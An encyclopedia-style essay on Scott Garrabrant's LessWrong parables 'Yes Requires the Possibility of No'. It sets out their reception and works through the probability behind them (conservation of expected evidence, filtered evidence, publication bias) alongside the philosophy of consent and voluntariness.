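# "Yes Requires the Possibility of No": Scott Garrabrant's parables on answers that could not have been otherwise

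## The nine parables and their reception

*Yes Requires the Possibility of No* is a short essay that Scott Garrabrant posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 May 2019. It consists of nine numbered parables, each a paragraph long, with no introduction or closing moral. In most of them, someone wants a particular answer when the opposite answer is impossible or very hard to give. They get the answer and find that it is worth less than it should have been. The title states the principle that a yes is worth having only if a no was possible.

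Garrabrant does research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In 2019 he and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training. The parables are about people who ask favours, check their opinions and read studies, and none of them mentions AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. Its operators call it "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and much of that art, as its members practise it, is probability theory. In *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2022) guessed that "Bayes" might be the most common non-trivial word in a printed collection of the site's essays.

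### Degrees of belief, and signals

The parables take for granted the site's view that belief comes in degrees. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 80% is about as sure of it as she would be of drawing a white ball from a bag of eight white balls and two black ones. Her confidence can change without her becoming certain or giving up the claim. A Bayesian is someone who assigns such probabilities to her beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability when she learns something new.

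A signal is anything a person observes and takes as evidence of whether a claim is true, such as an answer to a question, praise, a test result or a published study. How strong that evidence is depends on what the person would have observed if the claim had been false. For example, a smoke alarm that rings constantly is no evidence of a fire.

*"Yes, and—" Requires the Possibility of "No, Because—"*, an October 2025 LessWrong post that builds on the parables, expresses their point in terms of entropy, which in information theory measures how much the asker learns from an answer on average. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is −P(yes)·log P(yes) − P(no)·log P(no). With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is one bit if yes and no are equally likely. If the answer is certain to be yes, both terms are zero and the asker learns nothing. For most of Garrabrant's characters, a no is possible but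 awkward, frightening or expensive, and they cannot tell how much that influenced the yes they got.

### Assent from other people

The essay opens with a group that wants to try an activity that works only if everyone is keen. The members first make this requirement common knowledge. When they discuss the activity, several people say how great it is and how much they want to do it. Everyone does want to do it, but everyone also knows that it would have been awkward to say otherwise. They go ahead, and the activity goes poorly.

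The missing "no" in this parable is a member saying "I'd rather not". The group collectively made that answer unavailable by explaining beforehand how much harm a reluctant member would do. The members really were enthusiastic, but their conversation could not show it, because a half-hearted member would have made the same remarks. Garrabrant does not spell out why the activity failed, but he says at the start that doubt about other people's wishes would damage it, and the members were left with that doubt. One commenter concluded that a group in this position must be willing, during the discussion, to drop the activity altogether, and considered this a distinct and non-obvious skill.

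Bob's case has a culprit. He wants Charlie to do a task for him and words the request so that Charlie is afraid to refuse. Charlie does the task and resents Bob for it, though he would have been happy to do it otherwise. Bob gets his task done and loses Charlie's goodwill. He also loses the chance to find out that Charlie was willing all along. (Whether Bob has wronged Charlie as well is a question about consent, and a separate one.)

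In both stories the true answer was yes, so checking only whether the answers were correct would reveal nothing wrong. The harm is to what people could know about each other and, in Charlie's case, to how he feels about Bob.

One commenter on *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* reversed the parable of Bob and Charlie, arguing that a yes sometimes requires the *impossibility* of no, or at least very little room for one. If Bob is hiring a salesman and Charlie has applied, Bob may want Charlie to press him hard, because a salesman who cannot pressure Bob will not be able to pressure customers. The commenter thought the same might hold for choosing a partner or a leader. The example is good, but I doubt that it disproves the title's claim.

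Bob wants to learn whether Charlie can sell, and if Charlie failed to win him over in the interview, the answer would be no.

### A person's own inquiry

In four of the parables, the problem arises within one person's mind. In one, Alice wants to believe A, so she collects justifications for it and ignores the evidence against it. She still has a nagging thought that A may be false, because she cannot forget that she ruled out that answer herself. Garrabrant compares her with an Alice who searched without bias and found that A was true, and who would believe it more firmly. The biased search therefore deprives Alice of the conviction she wanted, even if A is true.

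Eve has an aversion to doing B and wants to get rid of it, so she tries an internal double crux, an exercise in which a person treats two conflicting impulses as parties to a disagreement and looks for what would change either one's mind. She casts one part of herself as rational, able to see that B is obviously good, and another as afraid. The rational part thinks the other is stupid and cannot imagine being persuaded that B is bad. The exercise fails, and Eve keeps both the aversion and the inner conflict. She had set up the exercise so that only the frightened part could lose, which gave that part no reason to give way.

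Frank's job or his relationship depends largely on his believing C, but he wants true beliefs and honestly tries to work out whether C is true. He mostly concludes that it is. However, he cannot tell whether he would have been able to reach the other conclusion with so much at stake. His circumstances may have made it impossible for him to answer no, even in good faith. He is left with lingering doubts about an inquiry that may have been perfectly sound.

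George could still get a no, but he chooses not to risk it. He believes D with 80% confidence, which is enough to secure the social benefits of believing it. Searching for evidence would probably raise his confidence to 90%, with a small chance of lowering it to 10%. He values the benefits, so he does not search. He gives up the likely gain in confidence, and if the search would have lowered it, he goes on believing something he would have learned was probably false. Garrabrant does not call this a mistake. Not searching may even serve George well if he cares mainly about the benefits, though it cannot make him more confident in D.

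### Praise, published studies and the Bayesian

Derek and Harry receive the answer. Derek has an accomplishment that other people often call great, but he has imposter syndrome, the persistent feeling that one's success is undeserved. This is partly because he wants to appear humble and partly because he does not trust himself. He sees many pressures to believe that the accomplishment is good, does not understand exactly how his own mind works, and worries that some bias makes him overrate it. He therefore discounts his own judgement that it is good. He lacks a possible no because he does not trust himself to conclude that the accomplishment is "not that good" if that were correct.

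Harry sees many studies that conclude E, but he doubts E because he believes that studies with this conclusion are more likely to be published, accepted and shared. The missing "no" would have come from studies that found otherwise, which never reached him. Editors, reviewers and readers filtered them out, perhaps without any of them meaning to. This hurts Harry, who cannot take the studies at face value, and also any researcher who tested E properly and found that it held.

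The last parable, unlike the earlier ones, has no social setting. A Bayesian wants to raise his probability for a proposition F and is afraid of lowering it. Every method he tries runs into what Garrabrant calls "an immovable wall", the conservation of expected evidence. According to this theorem, the average of the probabilities he might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, equals the probability he started with, so he can't have a chance of raising it without also risking lowering it.

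One commenter found it odd that a Bayesian would want a higher probability, since a probability that is too high is an error. Another replied that a belief can sometimes help make itself true, and that this is fairly common among humans, who are bad at hiding their reactions. This explains why a Bayesian might want a higher probability, but under the theorem, the Bayesian still cannot satisfy that wish by gathering evidence.

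### Reception

By 2026 the post had 302 points on the forum, nearly twice as many as any other post from May 2019. Soon after it appeared, a moderator added it to the site's curated list, saying that it made "an important point that I haven't actually seen made somewhere else", though the moderator had often had to explain that point to people. The moderator also praised the format, remarking that writers seldom use only a series of examples to point at a concept, even though such posts are easy to write.

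Members then nominated it for the *2019 Review*, in which LessWrong's users voted on the best posts of that year. Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts. Garrabrant's post came fifteenth among the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation points. In December 2021 LessWrong published a selection as *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four small books. The table of contents in Ben Pace's *Book Launch* (2021) lists the parables in the volume *Incentives*, directly before Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), which examines Garrabrant's title. More than fifty later posts and comments link to the parables, the earliest from a week after they appeared and the latest from July 2026. This evidence shows the post's standing only within one community and its neighbours, where readers already knew the theorem.

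Several of those readers said they already knew the idea but had lacked a name for it. One thought that the forum's best thinkers had understood and applied it before 2019 without a good label. Another, amazed that nobody had coined the phrase earlier, had searched online for a previous use and found none. A third had worked out the principle independently and written a post about it in Hebrew. That post begins with a woman who claimed to believe in finding her ideal diet by experimenting on herself, but found a reason to dismiss every result that contradicted her.

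The novelty is probably the breadth of the claim. The commenter who had written in Hebrew also mentioned a piece on personal boundaries, with a title to the effect that your yes means nothing if you can't say no. Another reader observed that many people understand the idea when it comes to consent but have never applied it to evidence. A LessWrong user who reviewed the post for the annual vote remembered it as being about cases like Charlie's, but noticed on rereading that most of the parables concern what a person can believe.

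One reader was "struggling to understand the goal of the post" and suggested that some of the parables illustrated the saying that the truth hurts, while others showed that people must take some things on faith. Someone replied that the title helps, and that each parable shows an agent who could run an honest process to get evidence but prefers one answer so much that he rigs the process and loses the evidence it would have given him. This summary fits Alice and Bob well, but it fits Frank badly because he tries to be honest, and it doesn't fit Harry at all because other people rigged the process.

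The puzzled reader was still unsatisfied and asked what anyone should do about it, such as how to get honest answers from people. One commenter advised going out of one's way to make it easy to say no. Another doubted that any single policy change would suit all nine cases, and thought it enough that the people in them could learn to recognise what the cases had in common.

### Parables from the comments

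One commenter argued that people who ask a question should take the no "in the face" when it comes. Another replied with an additional parable about Jill, who adopts that policy. It makes her feel brave and gives her more accurate information. After a while, though, she is unsure whether she wants to face the truth every time, because she doubts that she could admit it to herself if she did not. She has no concrete complaint about the policy, but she has made it impossible to decide against it, and she eventually stops forcing herself to face the truth.

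Irene wants to believe that G is an H, where H is a vague category. She finds that she can make the sentence more probable by broadening the definition of H until almost anything would count, but this makes the word less useful. A reader complained that this was too abstract, and the commenter who had invented Irene gave an example from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander argues that the word "lie" is useful because some statements are lies and others are not, so people who stretch it to cover honest but biased beliefs make others trust the word less.

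The same commenter invented Jessica, who posts on a platform that has likes but no downvotes and gets no likes. She can't tell whether nobody saw the post or many people saw it and all of them hated it. A reply pointed out that downvotes would not always remove the ambiguity, because on a site that shows only upvotes minus downvotes, a score of 1 could mean that no one cared or that a large audience was evenly split.

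## When a yes is evidence, and when silence is enough

Bob learned little from Charlie's yes because Charlie was afraid to give any other answer. Probability theory can say exactly how little. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the probability of the signal if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person's prior is how probable she thinks the claim is before she sees the signal, and her posterior is how probable she thinks it is afterwards. Bayes' rule, from which Bayesians take their name, connects the two:

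posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal | true) ÷ P(signal | false)

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The vertical bar means "given that the claim is". If the signal is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose an organiser is 70% sure that a colleague wants to join an outing. A keen colleague would say yes 99% of the time. A reluctant one would say yes 90% of the time, because refusing is awkward. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, so a yes raises the organiser's confidence from 70% to only 72%. If refusing were easy and a reluctant colleague said yes only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.9 and a yes would raise the organiser's confidence to 96%. The colleague could have said no in both cases, but a reluctant one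 would probably have done so only in the second.

The entropy account in Zack M. Davis's October 2025 post correctly gives a certain yes a score of zero. But if a colleague decides her answer by flipping a coin, it scores one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, even though it has nothing to do with whether she wants to come. A possible no is therefore necessary for a yes to be evidence, but not sufficient.

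Mutual information is a stricter measure that subtracts noise from the entropy of the answer. The noise is the average entropy the answer would still have for someone who already knew the truth. The coin-flipper's answer has one bit of entropy, all of it noise, so the mutual information is zero. The awkward colleague's answer has about 0.23 bits of entropy, of which 0.20 is noise, so the organiser learns about 0.03 bits on average.

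### Conservation of expected evidence

The organiser would have learned much more if the awkward colleague had said no. A no from her has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.10, and would have lowered the organiser's confidence from 70% to 19%. Before she answered, that confidence had a 96.3% chance of rising by about 2 percentage points and a 3.7% chance of falling by about 51. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are equal, at about 1.9 points each.

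They are equal whatever numbers one chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky derived the rule in three lines in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), the essay that gave Garrabrant's "immovable wall" its name. Let H be a claim and E a signal that may or may not appear. H is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

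The left side is the prior. The right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematics is older than the essay. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, LessWrong's reference entry, notes that it is also called the law of total expectation.

Yudkowsky illustrated the law with witch trials. The priest Friedrich Spee wrote in 1631 that the courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. But if good lives are more common among witches than among innocent women, bad lives must be less common among witches, because the two shares add up to 100% within each group. The court could have counted either a good life or a bad one against the accused, but not both. A spectator at a single trial would have heard only half of the argument, which might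 have sounded reasonable. Spee heard both halves because he was confessor to many condemned witches.

You can sometimes predict which way your beliefs will move, although people often summarize conservation of expected evidence as saying you can't. Abram Demski makes this point in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, posted three weeks after the parables. Suppose someone is nearly sure of a universal law of nature. On any given day she might see a counterexample and abandon the law, but she probably won't, and each day without one should make her slightly surer. She can therefore predict, with as much confidence as she has in the law itself, that her belief will rise. The theorem constrains the size of the changes as well as their direction, and here a small, likely rise balances a large, unlikely fall.

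Someone can also be highly confident and still predict that her confidence will probably fall. One of Demski's readers gave the example of a passenger waiting for a usually reliable hourly bus. She is fairly sure that she will arrive on time. In any given minute the bus will probably not come, and each minute without it makes her a little less sure. The small chance that it comes, which would make her nearly certain, balances the likely loss.

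The theorem also limits how much someone can expect a belief to change. If she gives a claim a probability of 1%, she cannot consistently think it more than 50% likely that some piece of evidence will raise that probability to 2%. Otherwise her average posterior would be above 1%, even if her probability fell to zero in every other case.

### Can Alice rig her search?

Alice, who wanted to believe A, looked only for evidence in its favour. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this could work. For example, people who want to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry in this way. He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the expected change in the evidence for that claim is positive, which conservation of expected evidence rules out.

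His example is someone who picks a creationist book over a biology textbook to weaken her belief in evolution. She expects the book to contain facts awkward for evolution, so her current belief should already account for them. The book will weaken her belief only if its facts are more awkward than she expected. If they are less awkward, it should strengthen her belief.

Salow sets aside several tricks that do change beliefs. A person could print the arguments against a claim in Comic Sans, or ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular and then forget having asked. The first works because of a flaw in how she weighs evidence, and the second because she forgets. Parfit's method may well work for a similar reason, since people tend to give too little weight to how they got their evidence. Alice does give it some weight, and her nagging thought is roughly the correction a good Bayesian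 would make.

### George's arithmetic

George believes D at 80%, and a search for evidence would take him to either 90% or 10%. Those three numbers fix the chance of each result. If p is the chance of the rise, then

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.8, so p = 0.875

The Alignment Forum's entry on the law expresses the same condition as a balance, in which the possible gain times its probability must equal the possible loss times its probability. An 87.5% chance of gaining 10 points balances a 12.5% chance of losing 70, because both products are 8.75 points. George can therefore correctly predict that a search will probably strengthen his belief, even though the average change he should expect is zero.

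The numbers also imply that the search would reassure George 98.4% of the time if D is true and 43.75% if D is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. An unfavourable result would be 36 times as likely if D is false as if it is true. So good news from this search would be weak evidence and bad news would be strong evidence, as with the awkward colleague.

George's refusal to look still makes sense, given what he wants. Suppose his friends accept him as long as his belief in D stays above 70%. If he doesn't search, he is certain to keep their acceptance. If he searches, he has a 12.5% chance of losing it, and he gains nothing if his belief rises to 90%. If the threshold were 85%, his friends would not accept him now, and searching would give him an 87.5% chance of acceptance. Searching can change his chance of acceptance even though the theorem fixes the average of his posteriors, because acceptance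 depends on whether his belief is above the threshold.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a well-known theorem that an informed decision never has a lower expected value than an uninformed one. George's situation falls outside the theorem rather than contradicting it, because his friends reward the belief itself and he has no later decision that the evidence could improve. The theorem would apply if he had to decide whether to act on D, gaining 1 if D is true, losing 2 if it is false, and getting nothing if he does not act. At 80% confidence he would act, with an expected gain of 0.4. If he could search first without reducing these payoffs, he would act if his confidence rose to 90% and hold back if it fell to 10%, and his expected gain would rise to about 0.61.

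George gives up accuracy by not searching. Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, shows that a person should never expect evidence to lower the probability she assigns to whichever answer is true. At present George gives the truth 80% if D is true and 20% if D is false, which averages 68% when weighted by his own confidence in D. Searching would raise that average to 82%, while his expected confidence in D would stay at 80%. George would search if he wanted to be right, and so would the Bayesian in the ninth parable if he cared more about the truth than about F.

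### Silence in place of a no

Demski did not object to the parables, but thought readers could easily misapply their title. He sometimes looks around, seriously considers whether he is dreaming, and concludes that he is awake. In a dream he may wrongly assume he is awake, but he almost never manages to carry out this check. The check therefore never gives the answer "dreaming", so a reader who took the title literally might call it worthless. Demski considers it a very good check, because he is almost always awake when he completes it.

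For example, suppose a person starts at even odds between waking and dreaming, and the check comes out "awake" in 90% of waking cases and 0.1% of dreams. Otherwise it gives no result. The likelihood ratio of an "awake" result is 900, so it raises her probability of being awake from 50% to 99.9%.

That silence is evidence too. It occurs in 10% of waking cases and 99.9% of dreams, so anyone who registered it should lower her probability of being awake to about 9%. The two posteriors, weighted by their chances of 45% and 55%, average out to the original 50%. Demski puts the general point in a formula, where obs(E) means that someone has observed E:

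P(H) = P(H | obs(E)) × P(obs(E)) + P(H | not obs(E)) × P(not obs(E))

The second term covers every case in which she does not observe E. Replacing it with obs(not E), where she observes that E is false, would be a mistake because she often observes neither. Demski sums up the correction as "'Yes' only requires the possibility of silence."

His second example comes from logic. If the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contain a contradiction, someone could derive it from the axioms themselves. Nobody can use the axioms to prove that they are consistent unless they are inconsistent, in which case they prove everything. A computer that searches for a contradiction can therefore never meaningfully report "consistent", but finding a contradiction would still settle the question.

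This refutes Garrabrant's title if the title means that someone must be able to give an explicit no, but not if it means only that the yes might not have come. One of Demski's readers defended the title this way. Demski accepted the defence, but he feared that the first reading was more common and preferred to add "or at least, silence" to the slogan. The parables fit the second, broader reading. Derek's admirers, for example, need not be willing to tell him that his accomplishment is poor. Their praise is evidence as long as they would have been less likely to bring up a poor accomplishment.

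Salow gives a case in which silence is as informative as a no. Someone who dreads hearing that she is unpopular asks a loyal friend to tell her so if she is popular and to say nothing otherwise. The scheme is pointless, because once the friend has had time to speak and hasn't, she knows she is unpopular.

The dreamer, unlike her, doesn't notice that the check has failed to happen, so she never drops to 9%. If she stays at 50%, her average confidence that she is awake, across waking and dreaming, is about 72%, well above the 50% she started with. Conservation of expected evidence applies to a reasoner who registers the silence as well as the yes, and a sleeping person doesn't register the silence. Her yes is still as reliable as before, and the error comes entirely from the nights when the check does not run.

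Salow thinks an ideal inquirer could never be in this position. Suppose the friend paints a white wall red if the inquirer is popular, and otherwise leaves it white and shines a red light on it. Some philosophers hold that seeing a wall that really is red gives her conclusive evidence that it is red, while being fooled by the light gives her no evidence either way. If so, she could look at the wall with a chance of good news and no risk of bad. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that people's evidence must always include what their evidence is. If he is right, silence always counts as evidence for an ideal inquirer, though a tired or sleeping person may fail to take it into account.

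The dream example also depends on the 0.1% figure. If people dreamed that they had done the check and passed in, say, half of all dreams, the ratio would fall to 1.8, and a pass would raise someone's confidence that they were awake from 50% to only 64%. Demski is sure of the mathematics but only moderately confident about dreams. He adds that doubting whether you are awake while you are awake doesn't help the dreamer, who is not following the policy. A reader objected that it might, since a habit of doubting during the day can carry over into dreams.

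This partly helps Frank, whose job or relationship depends on his believing C. Demski imagines someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to equal 12. Her wish may stop her from checking, but if she does check, it can't easily distort such basic arithmetic. Frank may not be able to trust his overall judgement of C, but he can look for steps in the argument that he would judge the same way whatever he hoped.

Silence also has a limited effect in conversation. Suppose a knowledgeable friend's claim raises a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 80%, and she asks for a reason. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance of hearing one, and a reason would raise her confidence to 90%, then hearing none should lower it to 60%. That is below 80%, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but above the 50% she started with. Demski therefore rejects the rule that a person who can't give a reason must be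 wrong. People can have good grounds they can't put into words, and how much weight the listener should give that possibility depends on how much she trusts them.

### Harry and the missing studies

Filtered evidence reaches an observer only if it points in a certain direction. Harry's published studies are an example. LessWrong's reference page *Filtered Evidence*, which lists the parables among its readings, says that such evidence can be very misleading but is still useful with care.

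Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) shows how misleading selective reporting can be. A coin lands heads 99% of the time, and someone flips it ten thousand times, getting about a hundred tails. A reporter who mentions only the tails can convince a trusting listener, without lying, that the coin nearly always lands tails. A listener who knew the number of flips, and knew that the reporter announced every tail and no heads, could work out from the same reports that tails came up about 1% of the time.

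The opposite error is to ignore anyone who argues for one side. Demski made this error for a while, after reading an essay in which Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" who writes down the conclusion he has been paid to reach and then looks for arguments to put above it. Demski came to think that a listener should disregard such arguments and ask only what made the speaker choose the conclusion. By that rule, a listener would reject a valid mathematical proof because its author had never tried to prove the opposite. Demski now says that "proof is proof", and weaker arguments differ from proofs only in degree.

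His advice is to estimate how convincing a one-sided case would look, given how selective it is, and then compare the actual case with that estimate. The listener should become more confident of the conclusion if the case is better than expected, and less confident if it is worse, even if the arguments sound good in isolation. Salow describes a juror who does this. After the prosecution presents a fairly strong case, she keeps an open mind, because she knew the prosecution would present only incriminating facts and the case was about as strong as she had expected. A weak defence would then persuade her that the defendant is guilty.

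One reader objected that how persuasive an arguer is may have little to do with how persuasive he ought to be. Demski agreed that this was a good point, since luck strongly affects what a selective search finds. The advice is most useful when the listener can calculate what to expect, as Harry sometimes can.

Suppose that a study of a false effect comes out positive 5% of the time, the usual error rate, and that a study of a real effect comes out positive 80% of the time, a common target known as 80% power. If journals publish only positive results, the number that Harry should expect to see depends on how many studies researchers attempted:

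| Studies attempted | Positive results if E is false | Positive results if E is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 |
| 160 | 8 | 128 |

If Harry knows that researchers ran twenty studies, then one positive result is strong evidence that the effect isn't real, and sixteen are strong evidence that it is. He doesn't need to read the negative studies, because he can count them by subtraction. If he sees eight positive studies and has no idea how many others there were, he can't tell whether the effect is real, because eight is what a real effect would produce in ten attempts and also what chance would produce in 160.

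The same filter weakens the evidence from a single study. If only one team ran the study, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises Harry's probability for E from 50% to 94%. Now suppose twenty teams ran it and Harry learns only that at least one got a positive result. This would happen 64% of the time even if E were false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 and his probability rises only to 61%.

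Harry's doubt is therefore reasonable as a first reaction, but he should then look for a count of the attempts, for example in a public register where researchers enter each study before they run it. Yudkowsky makes the related point that writing down predictions in advance stops scientists from counting every outcome as support. The calculation assumes that a false effect comes out positive only 5% of the time. If researchers try several analyses of the same data and report whichever one works, the rate will be higher, and Harry will need to know how many analyses they tried as well as how many studies they ran.

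## Consent, requests and honest feedback

Bob frightened Charlie into agreeing, so Bob cannot tell from Charlie's yes whether he was willing. Bob may also have wronged Charlie, who resents him for what Garrabrant calls "violating his consent". Garrabrant's title is right about what Bob can learn, but much less certain as a claim about what makes consent valid.

### What Bob gains by frightening Charlie

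Suppose Bob, like the organiser of the outing, starts out 70% sure that Charlie is willing. When refusing is safe, 95% of willing people and 10% of unwilling people say yes. When refusing is frightening, 98% of willing people and 90% of unwilling people say yes. As with the organiser's colleague, a yes raises Bob's confidence to 96% if refusing is safe, but only to 72% if it is frightening. Fear also makes a no less informative, since it lowers his confidence to 32% rather than 11%.

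In 100 such requests, 70 to willing people and 30 to unwilling ones, Bob would get about 70 yeses if refusing were safe and about 96 if it were frightening. Of the 26 extra yeses, 24 would come from people who don't want to do the task. Pressure therefore helps Bob if he doesn't mind using unwilling helpers, but it gets him almost no extra yeses from willing people like Charlie.

A commenter on *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* found two lessons in the parable, that evidence must be able to point either way and that consent requires easy refusal. Neither lesson seems to imply the other, though the commenter thought the one about evidence implied the one about consent, but not the reverse. If Bob has heard from Charlie's friend that Charlie said he would love to do the task, Bob knows that Charlie is willing, but Charlie still has a grievance if Bob threatens him. Charlie may instead be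 so eager to please that he agrees to everything, however easy Bob makes it to refuse. Bob then learns little from Charlie's yes, but he has done nothing wrong.

### Willing agreement without the power to refuse

In the seventeenth century John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. He wakes, is delighted by the company and stays. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave.

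Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, discusses a pair of cases from the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by an impenetrable fence. Daisy wants to leave her city, but it lies in a desert and she would die on the journey. Olsaretti counts an action as non-voluntary if the person does it because she has no acceptable alternative. Daisy therefore stays non-voluntarily, even though nobody is stopping her, while Wendy stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

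A person's reasons depend on what she believes, as Colburn shows with two bank managers. A robber points an empty gun at Hilda, who thinks it is loaded and opens the safe to save her life. He later points a loaded gun at Grace, who thinks it is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Only Grace acted voluntarily, even though Hilda was the one who could have refused safely.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar cases to argue against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The principle has everyday appeal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) introduces it with excuses such as "I had no choice."

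Frankfurt's character Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he would have given in to the threat, yet in fact acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, because the threat did not influence what he did.

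A critic could reply that Jones might still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against Black's wishes, Black would make him decide differently, perhaps by hypnotizing him or manipulating his brain. Jones happens to decide as Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he deserves as much praise or blame as if Black had not been there.

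With Black present, Jones would have done the same thing whatever he was inclined to do, so an onlooker who knows about Black and sees only the act learns nothing about what Jones wanted. Frankfurt's example therefore supports Garrabrant's title as a claim about evidence, but it undermines the matching claim that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

### What makes a yes valid

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan points out in a University of Oxford podcast (2026) that people use the word "consent" both for a bare yes and for a yes given with enough freedom, knowledge and capacity. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, calls consent valid if it releases someone from a duty. For example, a customer's consent releases her hairdresser from the duty not to cut her hair.

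Dougherty argues that consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and if she has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changes her incentives. For example, a club owner in financial trouble admits a customer to the VIP area to avoid losing $1,000. The owner's consent is valid if the customer threatened to stop coming, but not if he threatened to spread false rumours. The financial pressure on the owner is the same in both cases, so the difference must be whether the customer was entitled to make the threat.

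Bad alternatives alone do not invalidate consent. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient whose illness will leave her unable to work unless she has a risky operation. She asks for the operation, and the surgeon does nothing wrong by starting it. Her alternative is terrible, but nobody has wrongfully imposed it on her.

To invalidate consent, the penalty must also affect the decision. Suppose you have decided to let your sister stay in your spare room, and a villain then threatens to punish you if you change your mind. Dougherty thinks your consent can still be valid if the threat played no part in your continuing to give it. He contrasts this with Japa Pallikkathayil's account, on which coercion invalidates consent by removing an option the person is entitled to have. Pallikkathayil leaves open whether the missing option must have mattered to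 the decision. If it need not have mattered, Garrabrant's title holds for consent as well as for evidence. But it is hard to believe that your sister wrongs you by sleeping in a room you gladly lent her, as this would imply.

Charlie received no explicit threat, only a request worded so that he was afraid to refuse. Dougherty (2020) discusses such cases in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* and notes that people who menace others often keep it unclear whether they are making a threat, so that they can deny it later. He argues that consent is invalid if the person agrees because she thinks she might suffer an illegitimate penalty for refusing, even if nobody would have imposed it. He accepts that his view is hard on someone who takes a yes in good faith without knowing that the other person is afraid.

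The parable leaves out two facts that would settle Charlie's case: what he was afraid of, and whether that fear made him say yes. He has a legitimate complaint if he thought Bob would have him fired for refusing a personal favour, but probably not if he only expected Bob to be disappointed. Knowing that Charlie would have agreed anyway doesn't show whether fear made him say yes, because the same is true of both the Jones who panicked and the Jones who kept to his own decision. If Charlie agreed because he liked the task, his yes may be valid, and his complaint is only about the threat.

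(Strictly, Dougherty is writing about permission, whereas Charlie agrees to do something himself, which is closer to a promise. But Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, also excludes coercion and undue influence from the consent that binds people to agreements.)

Both Frankfurt and Colburn admit that it can be very hard to know which motive a person acted on. Charlie may not know his own motive, and Bob is in a worse position to judge. Even if a frightened person's yes can be valid, Bob has no good way to find out whether Charlie's is.

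### Asking for an honest answer

Requests for an opinion have the same problem. A commenter on *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* gave the example "Do I look fat in this outfit?" Many people ask for an honest answer and then punish anything except praise. Another reader had found it hard to stay friends with people like this. They got angry when they heard something negative, yet after hearing something positive, they would ask for reassurance that the reader would have told them if it were negative. The reader concluded that such people want someone to say something positive and also mean it.

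One participant in the discussion thought that people who ask for honesty should accept the consequences, just as a boxer who has agreed to be hit during the rounds can't reasonably take offence when his face hurts. Another doubted that most people have that much control over their emotions, and imagined a dinner guest who is asked for an honest opinion and suggests how the food could be better. The host sincerely welcomes the advice. Later, while choosing guests for another party, the host feels slightly tense at the thought of this guest and leaves him out, perhaps without remembering why.

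A guest who foresees this may praise the soup whatever it tastes like. The host then learns nothing from the praise, but has not wronged the guest, because people are free to choose whom they invite. So praise can stop being evidence about the soup even when nobody has a complaint about consent.

Adding the word "honest" to the question doesn't help much. One commenter observed that people who have a reason to lie also have a reason to say "honestly", and so do people who ask others to lie to them. Another suggested replying, "Why do you want an honest answer?", since the response may show whether the person really wants one. Someone who only wants support could ask for it, and a friend can give it without pretending to judge anything.

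### Making refusal cheap

The most practical advice in the comments is to look for noes. If you want help unloading a moving truck, you can tell a friend that you know he has other things to do, and that you can hire people if he is busy. As long as you really would hire someone, he can refuse without leaving you stranded, and if he agrees, he is less likely to resent it. You will probably get fewer yeses, but most of those you lose will be from people who would rather not have come.

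The wording of a question can also determine which answer is harder to give. One commenter advised teachers who are wondering whether to skip an explanation to ask who is familiar with the concept, rather than who is not. A student embarrassed to admit ignorance will keep quiet either way. The teacher will take his silence to mean that he understands if she asked who was unfamiliar with the concept, but that he may need the explanation if she asked who was familiar.

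Sometimes yes is the answer that has been ruled out. A reader quoted advice about impulse purchases, which people often try to control by asking themselves whether they really want the item. The question only works if the answer can be yes. Someone who has decided in advance that she can't possibly want the item is using the question to shame herself.

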